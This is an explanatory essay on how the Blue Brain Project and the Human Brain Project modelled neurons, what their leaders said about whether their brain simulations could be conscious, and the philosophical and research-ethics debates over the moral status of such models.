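# How large brain simulation projects handled the possibility of simulated consciousness

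## The brain simulation projects and why consciousness came up

The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project (HBP) built computer models of brains, starting from individual nerve cells. Blue Brain ran in Switzerland from 2005 to 2024 and worked mainly on the brains of rats and mice. The HBP, a European Union programme that ran from October 2013 to September 2023, initially aimed to simulate a whole human brain. Because human brains are conscious, this aim raised the question of whether a computer that reproduced the workings of a brain closely enough would have experiences, and whether the people running it would owe it anything. Until then, mostly philosophers had discussed this question.

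### From a rat column to a human brain

In June 2005 the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university, and IBM signed the agreement that launched Blue Brain and brought a BlueGene supercomputer to the campus. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded and directed the project, and the Swiss federal government funded it. His team's test case was the cortical column, a cylinder of tissue about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres tall from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*, the team had a first model column with simplified neurons in 2006 and an initial model of the rat column by November 2007.

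The finished column was static at first, and Markram (2012), writing in *Scientific American*, likened it to a column in a comatose brain. In 2008 the team gave it a simulated electrical jolt. Spikes, the brief pulses neurons use to signal to one another, spread through the column and oscillated between its layers as they do in slices of living tissue, and the activity continued after the stimulation stopped. By his account, nobody had programmed this behaviour, which followed from the way the team had built the circuit.

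Markram also used the article to pitch a much larger project. In 2010 Blue Brain had assembled a consortium to compete for one of the EU's new Flagship grants, and a key objective of its proposal was to reconstruct and simulate the whole human brain. The roadmap in the article set target dates of 2014 for a complete rodent brain and 2023 for a complete human brain. The European Commission announced on 28 January 2013 that the HBP had won a grant. The official aim was a little more guarded than the pitch. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the aim as to learn how the brain works and what goes wrong in brain disease, and eventually to "emulate its computational capabilities".

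The consortium expected the work to cost €1.19 billion, according to *Ethical challenges of human brain simulation*, a press release Uppsala University issued on the day of the announcement. The project received much less. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert review for the Commission, put EU funding at €607 million. *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* (Stahl and Bitsch, 2023) gave a core budget of more than €400 million, with national and other money in addition. The two figures probably cover different things.

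After hundreds of scientists protested in 2014 and a reform followed in 2015, the HBP shifted its focus from a single large simulation to shared tools. By 2019 its leaders were presenting it as a research infrastructure. *The Human Brain Project* (Amunts, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) lists brain simulation as one of twelve subprojects, including brain atlases, medical data and robotics. In 2023 the HBP left behind EBRAINS, a digital infrastructure of data, models and software, but no working copy of a human brain. Blue Brain continued working on the mouse brain. According to its website, the project closed at the end of 2024, and an independent non-profit foundation took up the work from 2025.

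### How a detailed simulation works

A neuron carries a voltage across its outer membrane. Pores in the membrane, called ion channels, let charged atoms through, which changes the voltage. When the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike. The spike runs along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it acts on other neurons. A simulation has an equation for each of these parts.

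In Blue Brain's models each neuron keeps its branching shape. The software divides the branches into short compartments and tracks the voltage in every one, using a form of the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out for squid nerve in 1952:

C × dV/dt = −Σ g(V − E) + I

Here V is the voltage, dV/dt its rate of change, and C the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The sum has one term for each kind of ion channel, where g measures how open the channels of that kind are and E is the voltage towards which they pull the membrane. I is the current from neighbouring compartments and synapses. Because g depends on the voltage, a small rise in voltage can open more channels, which raise it further and produce a spike.

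No one can solve millions of linked equations like this by hand, so the computer advances in small steps. It calculates how fast each voltage is changing, updates them all to a slightly later time, and repeats. NEURON, the standard program for this kind of model and the one Blue Brain used, has a default step of 0.025 milliseconds, so one second of brain time takes 40,000 steps.

Synapses link the equations. When a neuron fires, the program applies a delay for the signal to travel along its fibre, then opens channels in the receiving cell, which push that cell towards firing or away from it. Blue Brain's later models add considerable biological detail to the synapses. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a large rat model in which each synapse has a limited store of chemical packets. A spike releases them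 with a probability that depends on the calcium outside the cell, so the same synapse responds differently from one spike to the next.

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the Blue Brain team's best-known model, a simulated piece of rat cortex. The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices from two-week-old rats and traced the full shape of 1,009 of them. They sorted the cells into 55 types by shape, made varied copies, and placed about 31,000 in a virtual block of 0.29 cubic millimetres at the densities found in real tissue. They did not try to measure every connection, which nobody has done for a piece of rat cortex this size. Instead, the software could form a synapse wherever the branches of two cells came close, within limits taken from experiments. The model had about 37 million synapses and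 reproduced a range of laboratory findings without further tuning, but its wiring was generated statistically and does not match that of any individual rat.

The model also covers only a piece of a brain, so it lacks the constant input that real tissue receives from elsewhere. Isbister and colleagues compensated by feeding random noise into the cell bodies and adjusting ten numbers that governed the noise until the cells fired at realistic rates. Their virtual cortex could respond to simulated touch signals, but it had no body and no other brain regions, only a stand-in for some of those regions' input.

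Other groups use much simpler neurons. A "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron has no branches and a single voltage, which rises with input and leaks away without it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. These neurons need so little computation that a large machine can run billions of them.

### Sizes, and what they leave out

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Markram put the number at 200 million for a rat and 89 billion for a human, though the usual human figure is now 86 billion. By his count, Blue Brain's 2015 model had about one neuron for every 6,500 in a rat brain. The model that Isbister and colleagues describe, which the project first released in 2023, has roughly 140 times as many neurons as the 2015 model, or about a fiftieth of the number in a rat brain.

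The largest detailed simulation came from outside both projects. In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a model of the whole mouse cortex, built with the Allen Institute in Seattle and run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that the model took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. In September 2026 a Chinese team simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, running 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *CerebroSim*).

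| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Neurons in that animal's whole brain | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat cortex, Markram and colleagues | 31,000 | 37 million | 200 million | Branching, many compartments |
| Rat cortex, Isbister and colleagues | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | 200 million | Branching, many compartments |
| Mouse cortex, University of Electro-Communications | 9 million | 26 billion | 70 million | Branching, many compartments |
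| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 86 billion | Single voltage, integrate-and-fire |

The model in the bottom row looks like the machine Markram promised but falls far short of it. A model's neuron count is a poor guide to how much of a brain it captures. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each small region and the strength of the connections between regions, but below that level the wiring is random. The program doesn't store most of this wiring. Each time a neuron fires, a random-number generator recreates the same synapses from a seed. The synapses never change in strength, so the model cannot learn. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who co-led the mouse work, told GeekWire that simulations of this kind show what is technically feasible, but that getting a model to run does not make it "complete or accurate".

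The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes the project's final product as a reference model of the whole mouse brain. The model is detailed for most regions and simplified for the less well known ones. It captures average information about neurons and their connections and is not an exact copy of any one brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation only has to match what the original system does, while an emulation must also run the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably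 produce a made-up one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

By that test, Blue Brain's models lean towards emulation in method, because they compute the currents that make real neurons fire. But they fall far short of a whole brain emulation in scope and accuracy. A whole brain emulation would reproduce an entire brain closely enough to do what that brain does. "Brain simulation" is the safer name for everything the two projects built, since it ordinarily means a computer model that reproduces the activity of part of a brain at a chosen level of detail.

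### Consciousness, sentience and moral status

Consciousness here means having subjective experience. As the philosopher Thomas Nagel famously put it in 1974, there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. A being that saw colours but never felt anything good or bad would be conscious but not sentient. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others owe it some consideration. A dog has moral status, while a painting can deserve care because people value it. Many philosophers hold that sentience is enough for moral status, and some think that consciousness without pleasure or pain might be enough too.

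In brain simulation, the link between sentience and moral status is the pressing one because of what the models were for. Markram wanted a virtual brain on which researchers could study depression, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, and he wrote that any model would have to behave like a healthy brain and later fall ill as a real one does. Researchers could then repeat an experiment under as many conditions as they liked. This would be very convenient if the model felt nothing, but if it could suffer, researchers could cause suffering on a large scale. The concern would grow as the model reproduced the illness more accurately.

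Whether a simulation could feel anything depends largely on what consciousness is, which is disputed. One view, functionalism, holds that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, meaning how its parts affect one another, and not on what it is made of. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, because adding only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs in the right way. If consciousness resembles calculation in this respect, a computer that reproduced the organisation of a conscious brain would also be conscious.

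On the biological view, consciousness depends on living matter, or at least on physical processes that a digital computer only describes. The usual comparison is with digestion, since even a perfect simulation of a stomach digests no food. If consciousness is like digestion, adding neurons and ion channels to a brain simulation will make it more accurate but never conscious.

Neither view settles much about the models in the table. Someone who accepts the organisation view still has to say which organisation matters and how closely a copy must match it, and can reasonably doubt that a simulated fragment of rat cortex driven by noise qualifies. If the biological view is true, ordinary computers raise no worry about consciousness, but nobody has shown that it is true. If the organisation view is true, the projects' success is morally awkward, because every gain in realism would bring a model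 closer to whatever makes brains conscious.

From the outset, the HBP planned to assign about 5% of its researchers to a division for ethics and society. Kathinka Evers, a philosopher and one of the division's leaders, said in the press release from Uppsala University that a main challenge was to analyse what simulating a brain means, including its consequences for our understanding of mind, identity and consciousness. Ten years later, *The blue brain project* (Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2023), an editorial in a neuroscience journal, still listed as unresolved whether consciousness could emerge in Blue Brain's models and how to treat any conscious entities that resulted.

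### A subject that research ethics did not recognise

Research ethics developed to protect subjects with living bodies, namely people and animals. The main international text on research with people is the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, which requires informed consent and review by an independent committee. The EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments protects live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, and requires an official evaluation that weighs the expected harm against the expected benefit.

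The rules that protect human and animal research subjects do not cover a simulated brain. It cannot consent to an experiment and has no guardian to consent for it. It is also not a live vertebrate, even when all its equations are derived from one. Animal protection law covered the rats whose brain slices supplied Blue Brain's recordings, but an experiment on the model built from those recordings was legally just a computing job.

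The existing rules also gave researchers a reason to welcome simulation. Since the 1950s, animal ethics has included the principle of replacement, under which scientists should use a method without live animals wherever one will do. The 2010 directive made that principle law, and a computer model is a clear example of such a method. Markram used this point to argue for the HBP. He said that ethical concerns limit what scientists may do to human brains, and that knocking out a gene in mice requires breeding animals and is sometimes impossible because the embryos die, while in a virtual brain a researcher could delete the gene and observe what happens. An ethics committee using these rules would have counted the simulation as a way to spare subjects from harm and would have had no reason to ask whether the simulation might itself be a subject.

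## What project leaders said about conscious simulations

No ethics committee was required to ask whether a brain simulation could be conscious, so the projects' leaders mostly faced the question in interviews and at conferences. They generally admitted that nobody knew the answer. Over the years, their statements differed on how likely a conscious simulation was, whether they were trying to make one, and who should think about the consequences.

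### Markram's first descriptions of Blue Brain

Blue Brain was seven months old when Markram (2006) made the case for it in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. He wrote that the project would simulate mammalian brains with great biological accuracy and ultimately study how intelligence emerges. He saw no fundamental obstacle to modelling a brain and thought a cell-by-cell model of a whole one would probably take a decade. The article lists ten things scientists could learn from such models, including how brain diseases arise and how to treat them. Consciousness comes up only in the last sentence, where Markram predicted that Blue Brain would help to generate new theories of it. The prediction was modest, since a model could help scientists to theorise about consciousness without being conscious itself. Markram did not discuss ethics.

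Markram was bolder in a talk at an IBM conference that year, *The Blue Brain Project and the Emergence of Perceptions* (Markram, 2006). He described the dream of building a robot whose brain was virtually a copy of ours, and he speculated about where perception happens. Neuroscientists usually look for it in patterns of spikes, but Markram suggested that perceptions might form as patterns of voltage across the dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive their input, and that spikes only maintain and animate them. His team had already tried the idea on the simulated column by mapping its voltages in three dimensions, and he reported that complex shapes appeared once the neurons were connected.

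Markram presented this idea as a "what if", and few neuroscientists would accept it as an account of perception. But Blue Brain's models compute those same voltages. If he was right, and if reproducing the voltages in a computer is enough, even a small piece of simulated cortex might have something like perceptions.

His timescales varied too. In February 2006 he wrote of a timescale of a decade, but in May, according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he said the project would probably outlive everyone and might not be finished "in our lifetime".

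### From "everything" to "if"

Markram's most quoted remark on simulated consciousness comes from a magazine profile, *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008). In it, Markram says that a brain built right "will do everything". When Lehrer asks whether that includes self-consciousness, Markram smiles and replies, "When I say everything, I mean everything."

Lehrer wrote the lines about the ghost, microchips turning themselves into a mind, and a supercomputer thinking, but Markram's own words elsewhere in the profile go almost as far. He described consciousness as a massive amount of information passing between brain cells, and said that if you could model it precisely, "I don't know why you wouldn't be able to generate a conscious mind". This view is close to functionalism. He also planned to put a simulated rat brain into a robot, let it learn from its own sensations, and work out from its activity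 what it was experiencing. He acknowledged that the project might not produce a conscious computer, but said that result would be just as interesting because scientists would then have to ask what was missing.

In his 2009 TED talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, Markram said the project's mission was to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. He thought ten years would be enough, and promised that if the team succeeded, it would send a hologram to give a talk at TED.

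The following year, Kushner (2010) asked Markram in *The Man Who Builds Brains* what Blue Brain had learned so far. Markram said that the simulated column had begun to show gamma oscillations, a fast rhythm that nobody had programmed in, and that a famous theory treats this rhythm as the basis of consciousness. He added that he didn't think Blue Brain was conscious "at this point", but gave no reason. The phrase "a truly conscious machine", which appears under the interview's headline, was the magazine's, not his. Markram said it was hard to know how much detail consciousness needs. He compared its emergence to a liquid turning into a gas, and hoped the project would find out where the change happens.

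Kushner also asked Markram about the charge that he was playing God. Markram answered that scientists should not be afraid of the truth, that understanding the brain could resolve human conflicts, and that his team was "just trying to build a little model". He did not mention the model's own interests. Earlier in the conversation, though, he had given a partly moral reason for working on rodents, saying he was not prepared to sacrifice a lot of cats or primates.

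Markram eventually wrote that people had misunderstood his "everything" remark. Pallensen published Markram's emailed replies in *Did the Universe evolve the “Blue Brain Project” to become aware of itself?* (2012). Markram said he had meant that a single model should include everything scientists can measure and describe. If consciousness emerged from such a detailed model, he wrote, scientists would understand how the brain produces it, and if it didn't, they would know that "it takes more". Pallensen took this to mean that Blue Brain would become self-aware, which Markram had not said.

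The correction is only partly convincing. In the exchange that Lehrer reported, the question was specifically about self-consciousness, and the correction doesn't explain the remark about generating a conscious mind. Lehrer's reporting deserves some caution because he admitted in 2012 to inventing quotations in a book, but Markram disputed what the line meant, not that he had said it. In Markram's favour, the "if" was not new, since he had told Lehrer in 2008 that the attempt might fail. Most likely, he expected a good enough model to be conscious, didn't know how good it would have to be, and stressed one point or the other depending on who was asking.

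### Selling a virtual patient

During the HBP's bid for EU money, Markram played down what the first human models could do. In Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain*, he said a finished model would still have to learn to sense, act and make decisions. It would learn in slow motion, by controlling a virtual agent in a virtual world. He said early versions would be "nowhere near as intelligent as humans".

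This answer was sensible about intelligence but has little bearing on sentience. Mice are nowhere near as intelligent as humans either, yet the law protects them because they can suffer. In the same interview, Markram said researchers would disrupt the model at any level, from genes to whole brain regions, to look for the weak points behind some 560 brain diseases.

In Scientific American (2012), Markram imagined scientists reserving time on the digital brain as astronomers do on the biggest telescopes. Many of the people experimenting on the model would then have worked outside the project, so any safeguard would have had to apply to them too.

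### The Montreal exchange

After the HBP had started, Markram attended a meeting in Montreal for the thirtieth anniversary of the McConnell Brain Imaging Centre. According to The McGill Daily's *Simulating the human brain*, the centre's former director, neuroscientist Albert Gjedde, asked Markram whether he would be allowed to turn his simulated brain off if it became conscious. Markram replied that the rights of a future brain simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the HBP.

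The newspaper quoted only that fragment, so he may have said more. In it, he treated the question as legitimate and correctly said that the HBP had people to study it, but he did not say whether he would be allowed to turn the simulation off or who would decide. Researchers can save a program's state and resume it later, so turning a simulation off might be more like anaesthesia than death. Modelling severe depression in a conscious simulation and leaving it running could be much worse.

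In the panel discussion, Markram said that simulations in the near term would be simpler than biology "by a factor of billions", and that technology would capture all the detail in about 100 years. This is compatible with the HBP's target of 2023 if that target was a first draft at the level of cells. The 100-year estimate applies to conscious simulations only if consciousness needs all the biological detail, and Markram had told Kushner that it was hard to say how much it needs.

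The McGill Daily was far more definite than the scientists it quoted. It claimed that most philosophers of mind expect a sufficiently advanced simulation to feel pleasure and pain, and concluded that experimenting on one without its consent would be unethical. It did not attribute either view to Markram or anyone else on the panel.

### Richard Walker's answers for the HBP

The HBP's official spokesperson, Richard Walker, spoke about consciousness at more length in a 2015 interview in Geneva, published in *Richard Walker, Human Brain Project* (Greguric, 2017). Greguric asked him whether the artificial brain would have the same intelligence and consciousness as humans.

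Walker said that conscious people and animals show synchronised activity across different areas of the brain, and that people under anaesthesia do not. The HBP's models, he said, would "definitely simulate those neural states". Whether this would make them conscious was such a big philosophical question that he did not know how to test it. He doubted that science could answer it with the models available at the time and thought it would come down to "a public judgment".

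This is the most direct statement by either project's leaders about what the models would do, but it was a forecast. The most detailed model at the time covered one small piece of rat cortex, so it could not show synchrony between distant brain areas. Walker also oversimplified the scientific dispute by citing the neuroscientist Christof Koch as someone who believes that any sufficiently complex system, including a computer, can be conscious. But Koch and his colleague Giulio Tononi argued in 2015 that a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain.

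Greguric then asked about the project's most serious potential danger and the ethical issues its committee had discussed. Walker said the two big issues so far were the privacy of medical data, including patients' consent to its use, and dual use, meaning the military use of civilian research. He called the first the priority. He said a third issue, the effect on employment and the economy, was coming up. He did not include conscious simulations among these issues, although he had just said that the models would reproduce the brain states that go with consciousness.

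Walker may have left out conscious simulations because the HBP's ethics committee could act on dual use but had no clear way to act on them. He could point to a commitment not to work directly with military organisations, while nobody had a test for consciousness or an obvious rule to propose. It seems less likely that he left them out because they were so far off. The project aimed to simulate a human brain by 2023, eight years away, and the committee had already formed a working group on dual use, which Walker put five to ten years away.

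When Greguric asked about the ethical implications of simulating a human brain, Walker listed the five streams of the HBP's ethics programme, one of which was philosophical analysis "with initial focus on simulation". He did not say what conclusions the philosophers had reached or how the modellers would use them.

### Blue Brain's denial

By 2020 Markram was describing his earlier promises differently. In *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, Mackenzie asked whether he had failed, since the ten years he had announced at TED were over. Markram said that his public remarks were "vision statements", and that the media's version of the goal was quite different from the scientific milestones in the grants. Looking back at the HBP, he said he would do more to counter the hype and would stress that simulation complements animal experiments and does not replace them. He did not mention the moral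 status of simulations among the things he would change.

The *FAQ* on the Blue Brain Project's website, in a version from 2022 or later, includes the question of whether a digital model of the human brain would be conscious. The team answered that simulating consciousness had never been the project's goal and was not a goal of the Human Brain Project either. It blamed the media for the attention to the subject.

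This may well be right as a description of the project's formal goals. In 2006 Markram had offered new theories of consciousness as a result of the work, and his later remarks about a conscious machine were predictions rather than milestones. But the media did not invent the connection, since Markram had talked about it himself in many interviews. The *FAQ* also states that simulating the human brain is not Blue Brain's goal, which is hard to reconcile with the mission he had announced at TED.

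People are responsible for the foreseeable side effects of their work as well as its aims, so whether a project aimed to create consciousness matters less than it might seem. A laboratory that infects mice to test a vaccine needs permission even though their suffering isn't its goal.

The team wrote that nobody knows what consciousness requires. If it depends on every interaction between atoms, simulating it will probably be impossible for decades or even centuries. If the basic interactions between neurons are enough, something that looks like consciousness could begin to appear. But the team said a simulation of consciousness would not be consciousness itself, so it would mostly be useful for studying how consciousness emerges.

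The last step does not follow from the first, because if nobody knows what consciousness requires, nobody can rule out that a simulation has it. The team could have defended the step by arguing that consciousness depends on living matter, but the *FAQ* contains no such argument. The step also reverses what Markram told Lehrer in 2008, that he saw no reason why a precise model would not generate a conscious mind.

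### Nobody's job at Blue Brain

According to Mackenzie's interview, independent scientists regularly checked Blue Brain's progress against its scientific roadmap. These reviews did not cover ethics, and the official approval that animal experiments need did not cover the simulations.

Neither the *FAQ* nor Markram's 2006 article and interviews mention Blue Brain having its own ethics board or a procedure for deciding what to do about a model that might be conscious. Blue Brain could still have had either one.

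Blue Brain was a partner in the HBP and led it for the first two years, but the *FAQ* puts the HBP's share of Blue Brain's budget at about 5%. So the HBP's ethics bodies, the "ethics part" that Markram mentioned in Montreal, probably had no authority over most of Blue Brain's own modelling.

There is a fair case for leaving the question to others. Neuroscientists have no special expertise in moral status, the detailed models were tiny fragments of rodent brain, and a project that pays philosophers to study simulation is doing more than most. But Markram proposed to settle the scientific question by building the model and seeing whether consciousness emerged. If it did, a conscious being would already exist, perhaps with simulated Alzheimer's disease. The researchers might not notice that it was conscious if Walker was right that nobody knew how to test for consciousness.

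Philosophers could have helped in advance only if the modellers had agreed when to stop and consult them. Even without a theory of consciousness, the leaders could have picked a practical trigger, such as the first whole-brain model, the first closed loop with a virtual body, or the appearance of the synchrony that Walker described. Neither Walker nor Markram proposed one in these interviews.

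## Arguments over whether a simulated brain could be conscious

While Markram and Walker answered the question in interviews, philosophers inside and outside the HBP argued about it in print. In *Brain simulation and personhood* (2014), Daniel Lim warned that a simulation run by the HBP could be a person. The project's ethics staff knew of his paper but gave it little weight. In *Beyond Research Ethics* (2019), Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues placed this possibility among the "more speculative" questions the HBP faced, at the far end of a range that began with protecting human research subjects.

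### From the project's goals to a person

The HBP's own goals supply most of an argument for Lim's concern:

1. The HBP will run a simulation of a whole human brain.
2. The simulation will copy the features of the brain that produce a human mind.
3. Anything with those features has a human mind, whatever its material.
4. Anything with a human mind is a person.
5. Experimenting on a person without consent is wrong.

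Nobody planned to ask a simulation for its consent. So if all five statements are true, the Human Brain Project's planned experiments would be wrong. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of the statements.

The claim about a whole brain came from the HBP's own website, which *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures* quotes on the aim of the Brain Simulation Platform: "a brain and its workings being replicated on a computer". This prediction turned out to be false. Even in the early years, Pär Segerdahl, a philosopher who edits the ethics blog of Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics and Bioethics, expected the project to produce simulations of limited functions, often in the mouse brain. The review *How Blue is the Sky?* describes the digital mind as a myth that helped to promote the science. But when Lim was writing in 2014, the HBP still promised to simulate a human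 brain, and it was fair to ask what would follow if it succeeded.

It is much harder to say whether the simulation would copy the right features. The online essay *Is the mind a program?* separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that a simulation of unlimited accuracy would be conscious. The other is that a simplified simulation, small enough to run on a computer that fits on Earth, would have the same experience as the brain it models. The HBP could only have built a simplified simulation, so a functionalist needs the second, stronger claim to reach Lim's conclusion.

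Nobody knows how much a simulation could simplify a brain without ruling out consciousness. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, accept that some of a brain's high-level properties may not depend on all its low-level details. But they also cite the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that functionalism is more demanding than it looks. In her view, a function that breaks down into simple independent parts can run on many kinds of hardware, but a complex, integrated function such as consciousness puts far more constraints on what carries it out, perhaps down to very fine detail. If Cao is right, a functionalist can consistently deny that any of the models built so far is conscious.

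The claim that the material does not matter is the core of functionalism. Its best-known critic, the philosopher John Searle, agreed that the brain is a machine and that people might one day build a conscious one. But according to Closer To Truth, he denied that a simulation of brain states, however detailed, could be conscious, because he thought consciousness needs the brain's biological processes. Other critics, in the "Dancing with Pixies" debate, argue that if running a program were enough for consciousness, almost any physical object would be conscious.

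The philosopher David Chalmers defends functionalism with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that send and receive exactly the same signals. The person keeps talking and acting as before, because every remaining neuron gets the same input. If consciousness needed living tissue, it would either vanish with the replacement of a single neuron or fade away while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the person would remain conscious. This is a good argument about chips that match neurons in every way that affects their neighbours, but it offers little support for consciousness in a simplified simulation, because simplified neurons would not send the same signals.

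Even a simulation with a mind might not be a person. Philosophers usually reserve the word "person" for beings that can reason and are aware of themselves, and a new brain model that had learned nothing might lack both abilities. Farisco and colleagues describe human consciousness as developing in stages. They find the lowest stage, "minimal consciousness", in rats and mice, which form representations of their surroundings, remember them, and use them to approach some things and avoid others. Children recognize themselves by the end of their second year, and full reflective consciousness develops only after the age of three to five. A simulated brain without an upbringing might never get past the lowest stage.

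This helps the HBP less than it seems to. Farisco and colleagues also think that a human fetus of 25 to 30 weeks, whose brain is about as mature as a newborn rat's, would feel pain. A being does not have to be a person to suffer. The argument still works if we replace "person" with "sentient being" and conclude that the experiments need a strong justification. This version also applies to simulated mice.

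Doctors may enrol infants and unconscious patients in some studies without their consent if a guardian agrees and either the risk is low or the patient might benefit. A conscious simulation could in principle have a guardian too, but Markram's plan to disrupt the model at every level to find the causes of disease would very likely have failed to meet those conditions.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the simulation would copy the right features. None of the projects' models came close to a whole human brain, so the argument gives no strong reason to think that anyone experimented on a person. It does show that the HBP would have had to answer Lim if it had achieved everything it promised in 2013.

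### The fidelity dilemma

Markram wanted simulations to stand in for patients. The HBP philosophers Farisco and Evers worked this idea out most fully, with the computational neuroscientist Jeanette Hellgren Kotaleski, in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness* (2018). They proposed using brain simulations to help patients who are in a coma, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, or who are only minimally conscious.

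Research on these patients is technically and ethically difficult. In a simulation, researchers could record everything and try several drugs before giving one to the patient, which would spare patients some of the risk of research. The paper treats it as an advantage that researchers could manipulate the model without limit. It discusses the ethics of experimenting on the patients but not on the model.

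A model is a good substitute for a patient only if it responds as the patient would. Doctors have little reason to trust its predictions about recovery if it leaves out whatever makes a brain conscious. But a model that includes this may be conscious some of the time, and the reasons for sparing the patient may then apply to the model too.

A simulation of a comatose brain could start out unconscious and become conscious during an experiment. An accurate model of a deeply unconscious brain would presumably be unconscious too, so experiments on it would seem harmless at first, but their purpose would be to find a treatment that wakes the patient. A simulated treatment that worked would move the model into the state that accompanies consciousness in a living brain. The runs of most interest to doctors would therefore also be the most likely to involve a conscious subject, and researchers would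 probably repeat them many times.

The dilemma does not arise if the biological view of consciousness is right, because a brain model could predict a patient's recovery accurately without feeling anything. But researchers would have to be confident in that view to dismiss the dilemma, and accurate predictions would not support it over functionalism, since both views allow for a model that predicts well.

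For a functionalist, the practical way to avoid the risk of creating a conscious simulation is to model no more than the medical question requires. Farisco and colleagues borrow a scale of five kinds of large brain simulation. It runs from models that only show what a computer can run, and aren't meant to match biological data, to models accurate enough to connect to a person's brain or body and perhaps take over the job of the part they simulate. Many medical questions need something in between. For example, finding out how a drug changes the rhythm of one small circuit doesn't require simulating the whole brain.

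Cost also gives researchers a reason to build narrower models. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene describe emulation as a trade-off between better performance and the expense of collecting data and running the model. But detailed models may become cheaper, and some illnesses can't be modeled narrowly. Severe depression affects mood, sleep, memory and motivation together, so a useful model of it might have to include most of the brain.

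Another possible safeguard is to model only a typical brain, never a particular one. Farisco and colleagues think simulation can do no more than this for now, because brain activity is partly random and the brain's components change as they interact. Modellers can extract general rules and build an idealized brain from them, but they cannot reproduce a specific real one. Farisco had already warned in a 2015 blog post that a general simulation would lose what is special about the brain under treatment, a drawback for medicine. The moral benefit is also small. A simulation of a typical brain would avoid some awkward questions about identity because it would not be a copy of any patient, but if it could suffer, its suffering would matter just as much.

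### The experienced brain

Lim's worry assumes that researchers could copy a brain on its own. Kathinka Evers and the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai, who both worked in the HBP, questioned this assumption in *To simulate or not to simulate*, published in *Neuron* in October 2014. Evers led the HBP's philosophical research and sat on its Science and Infrastructure Board from 2013 to 2021, according to *Artificial Consciousness*, AI-PHI's announcement of a talk she gave later.

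Many scientists take understanding a system to mean being able to predict how it will behave under different conditions. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that neuroscientists could do this for only a limited number of basic functions. Dudai and Evers asked whether being able to simulate a brain function means understanding it. The question matters for Markram's plan to learn about consciousness by building a model and seeing whether consciousness appears. If a model can work without its builders knowing why, they might create a conscious one and learn very little about consciousness.

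Dudai and Evers also objected to treating the brain as a separate object. A living brain is always the result of its owner's experiences. It is also part of a body and, as Technology Networks reported, closely connected to the body's other adaptive systems. Evers thinks a realistic simulation has to include the brain's interactions with the body and with other people, because these constantly change the brain. She and Dudai used the term "experienced brain" for what should be simulated.

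As Segerdahl describes it, the point is that a model without a body or a history would simulate the brain's behaviour inaccurately. This does not mean that the model would have no experiences, and Segerdahl leaves that question open. He asks whether simulating an experienced brain, complete with body and social surroundings, would create consciousness, but does not answer.

Consciousness may not need constant contact with the world. People have vivid experiences in dreams, when they barely respond to their surroundings, and some patients with almost complete paralysis are fully conscious. But years of ordinary life have shaped these people's brains, so their cases do not show that a brain without such a past could be conscious.

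If experience leaves its traces in the strength and layout of synapses, an exact scan of an adult's brain would capture those traces, and a simulation built from the scan would start with them without having lived through the experiences. Blue Brain's models, whose wiring was generated statistically, started with no such traces. Dudai and Evers's reply is therefore quite strong against the models that the two projects built, but much weaker against an emulation copied from one person's brain.

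### Correlates without experience

In 2018, Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers concluded that simulating consciousness with large brain models "seems to be possible in principle". They thought scientists would probably soon be able to simulate the whole human brain at a single level, such as that of cells, but that simulating all its levels together was still far-fetched.

They meant that a model could reproduce the neural correlates of consciousness, the patterns of brain activity that accompany conscious states, not that it could have experiences. For example, a model might reproduce the synchronised firing that spreads across the cortex when someone notices a sound. They wrote that even a good simulation of perception would simulate it "not as an experience, but as a cerebral dynamics".

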